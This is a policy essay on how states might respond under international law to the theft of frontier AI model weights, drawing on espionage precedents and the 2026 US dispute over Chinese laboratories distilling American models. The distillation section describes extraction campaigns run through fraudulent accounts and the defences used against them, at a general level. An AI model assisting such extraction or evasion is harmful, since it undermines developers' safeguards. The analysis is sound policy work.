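The G20 pledge rests on a distinction that the United States has promoted for years. In this view, governments may collect intelligence to protect national security, including intelligence about foreign economies, but should not steal trade secrets and give them to their companies. Every major power collects intelligence for national security, and a state that stopped would know less about threats to itself. Stealing trade secrets to help companies puts the competitors that paid for the research at a disadvantage. The distinction also suits the United States because it has large intelligence agencies and many companies with valuable trade secrets.

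China and other countries have questioned whether the United States follows its own rule against stealing trade secrets to benefit domestic firms. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 allegedly showed that the US National Security Agency had targeted the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, said that if the reports were true, the motive was economic and strategic. China made similar complaints in 2014, after reports that the agency had broken into the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. American officials replied that they did not pass trade secrets to American firms. If so, the operations were within the American rule, but that would not reassure a company whose network the agency had entered.

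China and the United States also disagree about what counts as security. China's National Security Law of 2015 treats economic security as a foundation of national security, and the state owns many of the country's largest companies. A Chinese official could therefore regard helping an important industry as a security task. American officials could answer that this reasoning would excuse almost any theft and make the G20 pledge meaningless. International law does not settle the matter, because the Tallinn experts saw no legal difference between economic espionage and other kinds.

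The same frontier model can find flaws in an enemy's software and write code for a paying customer, so a state could steal one for security or commercial purposes. The G20 test depends on the thief's intention, which an outsider can rarely prove. An intelligence service that stole a model to use for hacking could call the theft ordinary intelligence work. The more American officials describe frontier models as national security assets, the more plausible that defence becomes. Evidence that a Chinese company later received the weights would weaken it, but Beijing could still say that the company was a military contractor, or that the decision to share the model came after the theft.

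A new commitment could avoid this problem by protecting certain models whatever the thief's purpose. Governments might promise not to copy the weights of any closed model above an agreed level of capability. That promise would also restrict the United States, whose agencies may want to know what Chinese models can do. A government could demand it without proving that the theft broke an existing rule, which makes it legally easier than accusing the other state of a violation.

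The UN cybercrime convention is a possible forum, though a poor one. UN members plan to meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating an additional protocol, and China has proposed that it include intellectual property offences (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). The European Union and Britain want evidence of a gap in existing law before they accept new offences. A protocol that followed the convention's approach would require states to punish criminals, so negotiators would have to add a separate promise about governments' own conduct.

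### What the victim may lawfully do

The victim state can respond with any unfriendly step that is itself lawful, even if the theft broke no international rule. It can expel diplomats, refuse visas, cancel talks or tighten export controls, as long as it respects its own treaty obligations. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets a government expel a diplomat without giving reasons, so the victim can do this without revealing intelligence. In the CCDCOE scenario, the victim lawfully responds by expelling several diplomats and indicting a company employee and members of a military unit. The accused state denies everything and expels the same number of diplomats.

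Countermeasures go further. They are acts that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take in answer to another state's unlawful act. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily. Under the articles:

- The other state must have committed an unlawful act against the state taking the countermeasure.
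- The purpose must be to make the other state meet its obligations, which can include ending the violation and repairing the harm. Punishment is not a permitted purpose.
- The victim must first call on the other state to comply, then give notice of the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice and offer if it has to act urgently to preserve its rights.
- The response must be proportionate to the injury, must not involve force, and should be reversible as far as possible. It must end once the other state has complied.

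The victim also carries the burden of proof. International courts tend to look for "clear and convincing evidence", according to CCDCOE, though the exact standard is unsettled. If a contractor carried out the theft, the victim would have to show that the state had instructed, directed or controlled the operation. A government that acts on a mistaken accusation may itself be breaking international law.

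Allies may not be able to take countermeasures in support of the injured state. Estonia has said they can, and New Zealand has shown some sympathy for the idea. France rejects it, and Canada sees too little state practice to support it. Allies can still expel diplomats or impose other lawful penalties.

### Disabling the stolen copy

Suppose the victim's intelligence service finds the stolen weights on a server in the other country and could delete them remotely. Most of the Tallinn experts would probably regard the operation as a violation of sovereignty, because deleting files and disrupting a computer are the kind of effects they had in mind. The victim would need a legal justification, and the obvious one is countermeasures.

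The main obstacle is the requirement of a prior unlawful act. If remote copying without damage is lawful, as the American position suggests, the victim has no violation to respond to, and the deletion becomes the first unlawful act. If intrusion alone is unlawful, as Buchan and the French government maintain, the victim can meet the requirement. The requirement is also easier to meet if a foreign agent took the weights from inside the country. The United States could avoid the question by relying on Ney's broader argument that customary law does not generally prohibit cyber operations below the level of force or coercive intervention, but that argument would leave China equally free to delete files in an American laboratory.

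Timing is another difficulty. *Transnational State-Sponsored Cyber Economic Espionage*, a study of the available remedies, found that countermeasures are typically unavailable because the spying may be over before the victim can attribute it. The intruders might have left the laboratory's network months earlier. The victim could reasonably reply that the harm remains unrepaired while the other state keeps the copy, and demand deletion as reparation. But countermeasures are meant to pressure a state to comply, and a victim that deletes the copy itself is imposing the remedy instead.

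A warning would probably defeat the operation, since the other state could make another copy first. Under the exception for urgent cases, the victim would not have to announce the countermeasure, but it would still have to call on the other state to delete the model, which would also warn it. Britain said in 2018 that it did not accept a duty to give notice in every case, particularly when responding to covert cyber intrusions, but other governments need not agree.

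Whether the operation was proportionate would depend on what else it damaged. Removing one set of files would be easier to defend than shutting down a data centre that also served hospitals or banks. If the server was in a third country that had done nothing wrong, the victim state could not justify violating that country's sovereignty as a countermeasure against the thief.

The victim might instead plead necessity, which does not require a prior unlawful act. Under the commission's articles, a state may break an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. The other state's possession of a powerful model would probably not meet that test. Reliable evidence that it was about to use the model to shut down a power grid might, but only if deleting the copy on that server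 would prevent the attack. The plea would be much weaker if the other state held copies elsewhere.

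## What does public confrontation achieve?

A government that confronts the thief in public can stop at an accusation or add penalties. The penalties differ in how quickly the government can impose them, how much evidence they expose and how much they hurt its own side.

### From a protest to export controls

The mildest instrument is a démarche, a formal protest or request that one government delivers to another, usually through an ambassador. It can stay secret, and governments often send one before accusing anyone publicly. The other five instruments in the table normally become public. The times listed are rough and assume officials have already decided who was responsible.

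| Instrument | Who decides in the United States | Time needed | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Démarche | State Department, with the White House in serious cases | Hours or days | Warns the other side, which can start hiding evidence |
| Joint attribution with allies | White House and State Department, plus each allied government | Weeks to months | Shared intelligence, and wording that the most cautious ally will accept |
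| Expulsion of diplomats | President or Secretary of State | Days | Usually the loss of as many of its own diplomats |
| Indictment | Prosecutors and a grand jury | Months to years | Evidence that must stand up in court |
| Sanctions | President sets up the programme, Treasury names most targets | Days to weeks under an existing programme | Lost business and retaliation |
| Export controls | Commerce Department, with other departments | Weeks to months | Lost sales and retaliation against supplies |

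Whether export controls are milder than sanctions depends on how a government uses them. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Adding one company to the list is milder than imposing blocking sanctions, which freeze the company's property and forbid Americans to deal with it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recommended starting with the Entity List for that reason. But restricting a whole country's access to advanced chips is harsher than either.

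The instruments also require different amounts of proof. To list a company, the Commerce Department needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company threatens American security or foreign policy interests, and the department can keep the supporting file secret. A prosecutor has to persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt, with evidence that the defence can examine. Export controls and sanctions are therefore easier to use than a trial when a victim state has good intelligence that it can't reveal.

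Charges against people in China rarely lead to a trial, because China does not extradite its citizens, but the charges can still restrict where a suspect travels. Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, in 2018, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aircraft engine secrets. The United States returned him to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

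China's ability to retaliate makes the harsher measures riskier. Just Security noted that American AI companies do little business in China, so Beijing has few ways to punish them directly. But it has already restricted exports of critical minerals, and the United States has very little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Chinese retaliation could therefore hurt American manufacturers that had nothing to do with the theft.

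### SolarWinds and Exchange

The United States used several of these instruments on one day in response to the SolarWinds hack. Hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to a network-management program from SolarWinds, an American company. About 18,000 customers installed an infected update, and the hackers then broke into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye exposed the operation in December 2020. On 15 April 2021 the Biden administration blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. It expelled ten Russian diplomats, sanctioned six Russian technology companies and restricted American banks' purchases of Russian government debt. The administration was also responding to Russian interference in the 2020 election, so the hack alone might have led to weaker measures.

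Moscow expelled ten American diplomats the next day, but the two presidents still met in Geneva in June. The SVR kept hacking. In October 2021 Microsoft reported that the same group had attacked more than 140 technology resellers and service providers since May and breached as many as 14. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the group had broken into its senior managers' email.

To justify punishing an operation that looked like ordinary spying, American officials pointed to its breadth and the burden on the private companies that had to clean up after it. That argument would be harder to make about stolen weights, since a careful thief might enter one laboratory, copy one set of files and leave everything else alone.

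Three months later, in the Exchange case, the United States gathered more allies but imposed fewer penalties. Hackers had broken into Microsoft Exchange email servers, exposing tens of thousands of organisations. On 19 July the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, the European Union and NATO published statements together. Washington and London blamed hackers tied to China's Ministry of State Security, while the EU described hacking from Chinese territory and did not directly accuse the government. Washington announced no sanctions, but the Justice Department charged four Chinese citizens the same day over a separate hacking campaign.

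Beijing rejected the accusation over the Microsoft Exchange hacking campaign and called the United States the largest source of cyberattacks. The American deputy secretary of state still arrived in Tianjin for talks six days later. Chinese hacking of American targets continued. In July 2023 Microsoft reported that a China-based group had entered email accounts at about 25 organisations, including US government agencies. In July 2025 Italian police arrested one suspect in the Exchange campaign, Xu Zewei, after he flew to Milan. American prosecutors accused him of taking part in it.

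There is little evidence that either US announcement made a foreign intelligence service stop, though nobody can tell how much hacking would have followed if the United States had stayed silent. Both announcements helped other victims look for the same intruders, which would have been worth doing even if neither Russia nor China changed its behaviour.

### Salt Typhoon and the trade truce

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a China-linked group that broke into American telecoms companies and stole call records. Its targets included phones that Donald Trump and JD Vance used during the 2024 election campaign. By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine American telecoms companies as victims. On 17 January 2025, three days before President Biden left office, the Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan company that it accused of direct involvement. In August agencies from 13 countries published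 a joint advisory that tied the campaign to three Chinese companies. The FBI said the hackers had reached at least 200 American organisations and been active in 80 countries.

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former US officials, that the Trump administration had halted plans to go further and sanction the Ministry of State Security itself. According to the newspaper, officials did not want to upset the trade truce that Trump and Xi Jinping had reached that autumn, and the administration would also hold back major new export controls.

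The report relied on unnamed officials, but Washington also held back publicly under the truce. Just Security noted that the United States had suspended, until November 2026, a Commerce Department rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a listed firm. The sanctions themselves might have achieved little, since a spy agency is unlikely to keep much property where American officials can freeze it. Washington therefore gave up little by dropping them. But China also had reason to conclude that even a very large espionage operation would matter less to Washington than trade, and a government considering stealing a model could conclude the same.

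### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the clearest success for any of these instruments in a case about AI. Beginning in May 2022, Ding copied more than a thousand files about the chips and software of Google's AI data centres to a personal account. During the same period he worked with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024. In January 2026, more than three and a half years after the first upload, a jury found him guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

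Prosecutors could win the case because Ding lived in California and his employer's records showed what he had copied. They did not have to prove that the Chinese government had ordered the theft, because economic espionage under American law requires that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. As evidence of this, they could cite Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme. The United States could therefore pursue the case without confronting China.

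For the same reason, the prosecution put little pressure on China. The case may deter other employees of AI companies, whom American police can arrest. It could not recover the information, just as convicting an insider would not bring back stolen weights.

### The 2026 dispute over distillation

The dispute over distillation is the closest test of how public confrontation over AI would work, although nobody in it alleges that Chinese companies took weights. American companies made the first accusations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused three Chinese laboratories of training their models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and a response, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000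 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic had better evidence than a victim of weight theft would probably have, because the copying went through its own customer accounts. It matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and compared MiniMax's traffic with the company's product plans. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns that month.

Two months later, on 22 April, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The next day the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" by entities mainly based in China. The office promised to share information with American companies and to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about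 DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

The copying continued. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* recounts that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts. Anthropic dated the campaign from 22 April to 5 June, so nearly all of it came after the memorandum and the démarche.

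In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the release had squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, reported that a senior White House official had accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Moonshot said its progress came from changes in the model's design, not from distillation. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when distillation amounted to theft.

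American officials also raised the matter in person that month, at meetings with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, first reported the exchange. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting in cases of intellectual-property theft, but it made no concrete commitment.

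In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI) and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through China's factories, but that the government documents do not instruct companies to distil American models.

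The agencies also made a mistake that outsiders could spot. They listed OpenAI's GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 did not come out until August. The error does not refute the main finding, which Anthropic and OpenAI support with their own evidence. A wrong date could do much more damage to an accusation that depended on secret intelligence alone.

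### Is distillation theft?

China's defence is strong partly because American companies also treat distillation as legitimate. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method", and OpenAI sells tools that let business customers do it, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Washington research organisation CNAS. Fortune (2026) noted that the boundary between the alleged theft and standard industry practice is unclear. American companies also trained their own models on text from the internet without asking most of the people who wrote it.

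The American complaint concerns how the Chinese companies got Claude's answers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used false accounts and resellers. Its terms also forbid customers to train competing models without permission. These are reasonable grounds for closing an account or suing, but weaker grounds for calling the result theft by a state, since breaching a company's terms of service is not automatically a crime.

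The two sides also dispute how much the copying helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. CNAS judged the threat serious enough for governments to act on but acknowledged that outsiders could not measure the gain. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without answers from American models, and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

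According to Just Security, American industry groups have objected to the proposed penalties because of the burden on cloud companies, which would have to check whether customers were connected to a listed laboratory. Full sanctions would also cause problems for American firms that have built products on Chinese models.

### What the accusations changed

The number of exchanges that Anthropic reported grew after the accusations. Anthropic later counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026 and more than 23 million by Moonshot, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). It also counted 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July and 3.4 million by Zhipu in June and July. The total is about 190 million, compared with 16 million in the February report. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and the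 reports cover different periods and companies. Even so, the figures contain no evidence that the February disclosure or the April démarche reduced the copying.

Zhipu's case shows the limits of the Entity List. The Commerce Department added the company to the list in January 2025 for helping China's military modernise. The listing made it harder for Zhipu to buy American technology, but did not stop it from using false accounts a year and a half later.

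Better defences seem to have had more effect than public confrontation. Anthropic reported that Zhipu first tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, found its protections too difficult and turned to an older model. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Zhipu fell behind schedule in November with its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards had improved (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The September advisory may have helped other companies by describing warning signs to look for. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also suggested sending suspected copiers to weaker models without telling them.

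Restrictions on chips may have a larger effect. Since 19 November, certain overseas data centres have needed an American licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all such access. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told the US broadcaster VOA that safeguards against distillation would have an effect sooner, but limits on computing power would do more to hold back the large training runs behind flagship models (VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026)). Washington did not present the rule as a punishment for distillation and would have had reasons to adopt it anyway.

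Officials did not follow through on the penalties they had threatened. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the Commerce Department had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. The department listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others in November after a scandal over chip exports.

The main distillation bill also stalled. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies responsible, require a public list of them and let the president freeze their property. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass it. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the measures under discussion at the end of November concerned chips and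 chipmaking equipment. By 4 December congressional leaders had cleared three of those for the final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but not the distillation bill. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation. Its sponsors introduced it on 22 October, and it went to the House science committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

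Allied governments were less visible than in the earlier hacking cases. In April the State Department asked its diplomats to warn them, but only American agencies signed the September advisory. No allied penalty over distillation had become public by early December. Other governments had less at stake, because the victims were American companies and businesses in other countries can download the resulting Chinese models.

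The dispute did little damage to top-level diplomacy. Trump and Xi held a summit in late September, weeks after the advisory, and the two governments then announced a channel for AI incidents. The Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres on 16 November, two days before a Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen where the presidents expected to see each other again. Beijing has reason to tolerate American accusations that do it no harm. It might react differently to sanctions on companies as large as Alibaba.

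The public pressure may have made some Chinese developers more careful. In recent months they have asked China's industry ministry what separates ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection, according to one person familiar with the discussions.

### Lessons for stolen weights

Controlling who can use a model and what it returns seems to have worked best against distillation, but it would be useless after a weight theft because the thief would no longer need the laboratory's servers.

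Chip restrictions would still matter, though they would limit wide commercial use more than a few intelligence operations. They may become less effective as Chinese chips improve. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware could sustain long training runs. Running a finished model is less demanding than training one.

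Sanctions and Entity List designations have more influence over companies than over spies. Alibaba and Moonshot want foreign customers and advanced chips, while the Ministry of State Security has little to lose from a listing. After a theft, the victim state could threaten to penalize any company that accepts the stolen weights or a model built from them. That might help confine the weights to the intelligence service that took them. The threat would be more credible if the government had carried out earlier threats, such as Bessent's.

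The victim would have a clearer complaint than in the distillation dispute, because breaking into a laboratory's computers is a crime under American law and no company would call it standard practice. It might still have difficulty finding allies. Governments joined the Exchange and Salt Typhoon statements partly because the hackers had entered networks in their own countries, whereas a weight theft might affect only one country. Washington would probably have to persuade other governments that the stolen model could help hackers attack their networks.

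Speed would also matter more. Six months passed between Anthropic's first report and the agencies' advisory, and the government had yet to impose a penalty for distillation. A stolen model would lose most of its lead during a campaign that slow, so the campaign would have to aim at discouraging the next theft.

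## Did the 2015 US–China agreement on commercial hacking work?

In September 2015, China and the United States each promised not to hack companies to help their own firms compete. This is the closest precedent for a promise not to steal model weights. Washington obtained China's promise through criminal charges, threats and private talks. Security researchers found that Chinese break-ins fell steeply around that time, but the decline had begun more than a year before the promise.

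### From the indictment to the summit

On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398, a hacking unit of the Chinese army. Its announcement, *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, described these as the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. The 31-count indictment named six American victims: a steelworkers' union and five companies, including Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and Alcoa.

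Prosecutors alleged that five officers carried out thefts that closely matched the needs of Chinese firms. They said that in 2010 one officer stole designs for nuclear plant pipes while Westinghouse was building four such plants in China and negotiating with a state-owned company. In 2012, they said, another stole files on the costs and legal strategy of the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, which was in a trade case against Chinese competitors. Prosecutors also said the officers' unit had assigned an officer to build a secret database about the steel industry for a state-owned company. These details are unusually good evidence of a commercial purpose, though none of the five officers has stood trial.

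Beijing protested at once and demanded that Washington withdraw the indictment. According to *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Chinese military had never stolen trade secrets, and China was a victim of large-scale American hacking. In response to the charges, China also suspended the China-US Cyber Working Group, so Washington lost an official channel for discussing hacking disputes.

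Obama prepared a stronger penalty the following spring. His executive order of 1 April 2015 lets the Treasury freeze the property of foreign hackers who seriously threaten American security or the economy (Federal Register, 2015). The Treasury can also freeze the property of a foreign company that receives or uses trade secrets knowing that hackers stole them, if the theft poses the same kind of threat. The order remains in force, and the Treasury used it in January 2025 against the Sichuan company it linked to Salt Typhoon. The Treasury could use the clause on recipients to penalise a company that knowingly accepted stolen weights, and it would not have to prove what the company meant to do with them.

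On 30 August 2015, shortly before Xi Jinping's first state visit to Washington, the Washington Post reported that US officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals that had profited from stolen secrets. The newspaper expected a decision within two weeks, according to Fortune (2015). Glaser and Vitello (2016), in *Xi's First State Visit to US*, wrote that the leak was meant to force action before Xi arrived.

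Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, visited Beijing at about the same time. She apparently warned that the summit would suffer unless China curbed the theft of trade secrets, and Xi agreed to send an envoy. He chose Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member in charge of the police and courts. Meng visited Washington from 9 to 12 September. He met Rice and the heads of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015). His delegation also met officials from the Treasury, the department that would have imposed the sanctions.

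An unnamed American official told the Washington Post that the talks had produced enough of a framework for the visit to go ahead, and that this had clearly been China's goal. *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all* (Hackett, 2015) reported that the administration seemed to have decided by 16 September to hold back the sanctions. Obama continued to press China publicly, telling business leaders that the dispute would strain relations if the two countries failed to resolve it.

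### What the two governments promised

Obama and Xi announced the agreement on 25 September. Its main commitment, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), is that "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The commitment covers trade secrets and other confidential business information, but it applies only to theft intended to give companies or industries a competitive advantage. The G20 adopted the same condition two months later.

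The commitment is narrow. A criminal gang's theft does not breach it unless a government knowingly supports the theft. Paying a laboratory employee to carry files out probably would not breach it either, because the commitment concerns theft by hacking. The fact sheet contains no promise to refrain from attacking each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, although Glaser and Vitello list one. It does record that both governments welcomed a UN report recommending such a promise.

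The agreement did not cover spying for national security, even on the scale of the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM). OPM disclosed the breach in June 2015, and the hackers turned out to have taken records on about 22 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. Days before the summit, the administration acknowledged that the hackers also had the fingerprints of 5.6 million federal employees, according to The Washington Times (2015). Intelligence agencies blamed China, but the administration had not formally accused it.

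Such records help a foreign intelligence service identify American officials and potential recruits, but they are of little use to a company. James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, said that June that American agencies would not have hesitated to take similar records from China. Lohn told the congressional commission in 2026 that the restraint Americans had hoped for "may or may not" have extended to the OPM records. The text of the promise gives little reason to think it did.

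The two governments also agreed to cooperate on cybercrime investigations and to hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year. The dialogue would review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help, and officials could use a hotline to escalate problems with those requests. China's participants included the Ministry of State Security.

At the first meeting, on 1 and 2 December 2015, officials set guidelines for requests and procedures for the hotline, and planned a joint exercise for the spring. They also discussed the OPM breach. China's state news agency then reported that an investigation had found the breach to be a criminal case, not a state operation. Chinese authorities had arrested a few hackers over it before the summit. The American government did not comment on the claim, and neither the dialogue nor the hotline gave it a way to test the evidence. The dialogue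 met twice more before Obama left office. The Trump administration replaced it with a new forum, where both governments reaffirmed the 2015 commitments in October 2017.

### What FireEye counted

The best public data on what Chinese hackers did after the agreement come from *Redline Drawn*, a 2016 report by the security company FireEye. FireEye reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. It counted 262 network break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these, 182 hit American networks and 80 hit networks in 25 other countries.

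Break-ins by Chinese groups fell 90 per cent in two years, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). The security company FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014. It saw another dip shortly before Xi's visit and thought China might have arranged that dip to avoid bad publicity. FireEye sold protection against such hackers, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the fall.

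The count is still a poor measure of whether China kept its promise. It covers only the networks that FireEye could observe, mostly its customers', and it includes intrusions of every kind, even spying that the agreement allowed. Laura Galante, FireEye's head of threat intelligence, said it was hard to know whether the remaining intruders worked for the state or had economic motives, according to Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016). But she said the company no longer saw data theft on the earlier scale.

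Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group had entered an American technology company in August 2015 and was still there the following March, collecting data on navigation software, probably to send it out of the network. Navigation software has military uses, so taking this data may not have been a violation. In spring 2016 three groups entered the networks of four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals for them, but FireEye did not see them take anything, so these break-ins do not prove a violation either.

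In the first months, American officials disagreed about whether China was complying. In November 2015 Bill Evanina, the US counterintelligence chief, said he had seen "no indication" that China had changed its behaviour. Anonymous officials told the Washington Post that the Chinese military had scaled back its theft of commercial secrets. Both accounts could have been right if the military had cut back while other Chinese hackers carried on.

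### The American findings of 2018

By 2018 the US government had concluded that China was breaking the agreement. In March the US Trade Representative reported that China still supported hacking of American companies for commercial purposes. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, but that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015.

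The most detailed accusation came on 20 December 2018, when the Justice Department charged two members of a hacking group known as APT10. Prosecutors said the men had worked with the Tianjin branch of the Ministry of State Security. According to the indictment, from about 2014 the group broke into companies that manage other businesses' computer systems and used that access to reach the clients' data. The victims were in at least 12 countries. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the hacking violated China's 2015 promise. Beijing called the accusations fabricated.

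These findings came during a trade war, when the Trump administration had reasons to emphasise Chinese violations. But Joyce's remark about the lower number of attacks did not support that emphasis, which makes his overall account more credible. Some of the hacking that prosecutors described in 2018 also happened before the agreement, so it did not breach it. In October, for example, they charged Chinese intelligence officers and hackers over the theft of jet engine technology in a campaign that ended in May 2015.

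### Why the break-ins fell

There are three competing explanations for the fall in detected hacking: China feared sanctions, Xi was reorganising the military and fighting corruption, or the hackers had learned to hide better. The dates of these events help to show which explanation is more likely.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2013 | Xi announces his campaign against corruption |
| May 2014 | The United States charges five Chinese officers |
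| Mid-2014 | FireEye's count begins to fall |
| April 2015 | Obama signs the sanctions order |
| August 2015 | The Washington Post reports that officials are preparing sanctions |
| September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the agreement |
| December 2015 | China moves its military hackers into a new force |

The sanctions threat came too late to have started the decline, though it may explain the dip before Xi's visit. It explains the diplomacy much better, since Xi sent his envoy within days of the threat leaking. Of the American measures, only the indictment came at the right time to have started the decline. FireEye thought the charges and the later threat of sanctions might have prompted Beijing to reconsider its operations. But the indictment concerned one unit, while the decline covered 72 groups that probably received very different amounts of state direction.

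Xi's campaign against corruption also fits the timing. It targeted officials and soldiers who used state resources for their own ends, and a military hacker who stole secrets for a friendly company would have been an obvious example. The military reorganisation is a weaker explanation for the start of the decline in hacking, because its main change came about 18 months after the decline began, but it could have helped to keep the number down. According to *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016), American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye in linking the decline to Xi. If they were right, China gave up little in September 2015, because Xi was already restricting this kind of hacking for his own reasons.

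Better concealment probably accounts for part of the fall. One group that FireEye tracked replaced many of its tools in late 2014, after a public report exposed one of them. The APT10 campaign, which began the same year, was harder for the final victims to notice because the intruders came in through a supplier the victims trusted. However, another group kept using the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016, and FireEye found no coordinated change in methods.

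Some hackers also seem to have switched targets. Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian security company Kaspersky reported a surge of spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea from late 2015, by groups whose tools relied on Chinese characters. One group appeared to have switched from American energy companies to Russian government and diplomatic targets, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016). Kaspersky could monitor Russian networks unusually well, so it may have overestimated the shift. But because the surge began soon after the agreement, it is some of the better evidence that the agreement itself changed what Chinese hackers did.

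On this evidence, the agreement probably did not cause most of the decline. Xi's campaign and the indictment are more likely to have started it, but the agreement may have helped keep commercial hacking low for a year or two.

### Faults that would matter for stolen weights

The agreement covered only theft with commercial intent but did not define that intent, and the G20 pledge has the same weakness. FireEye often saw hackers take data that could serve military, security and economic purposes equally well. Prosecutors in the 2014 indictment could point to the hackers' work for state-owned companies, but there would be no such link if an intelligence service kept a stolen model for its own use.

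The agreement gave neither government a right to inspect, so each had to rely on its own intelligence and on what security companies found. These sources worked fairly well for checking a promise not to steal, because a break-in leaves traces on the victim's network, but they would reveal little about how a state was using stolen model weights in its own data centres.

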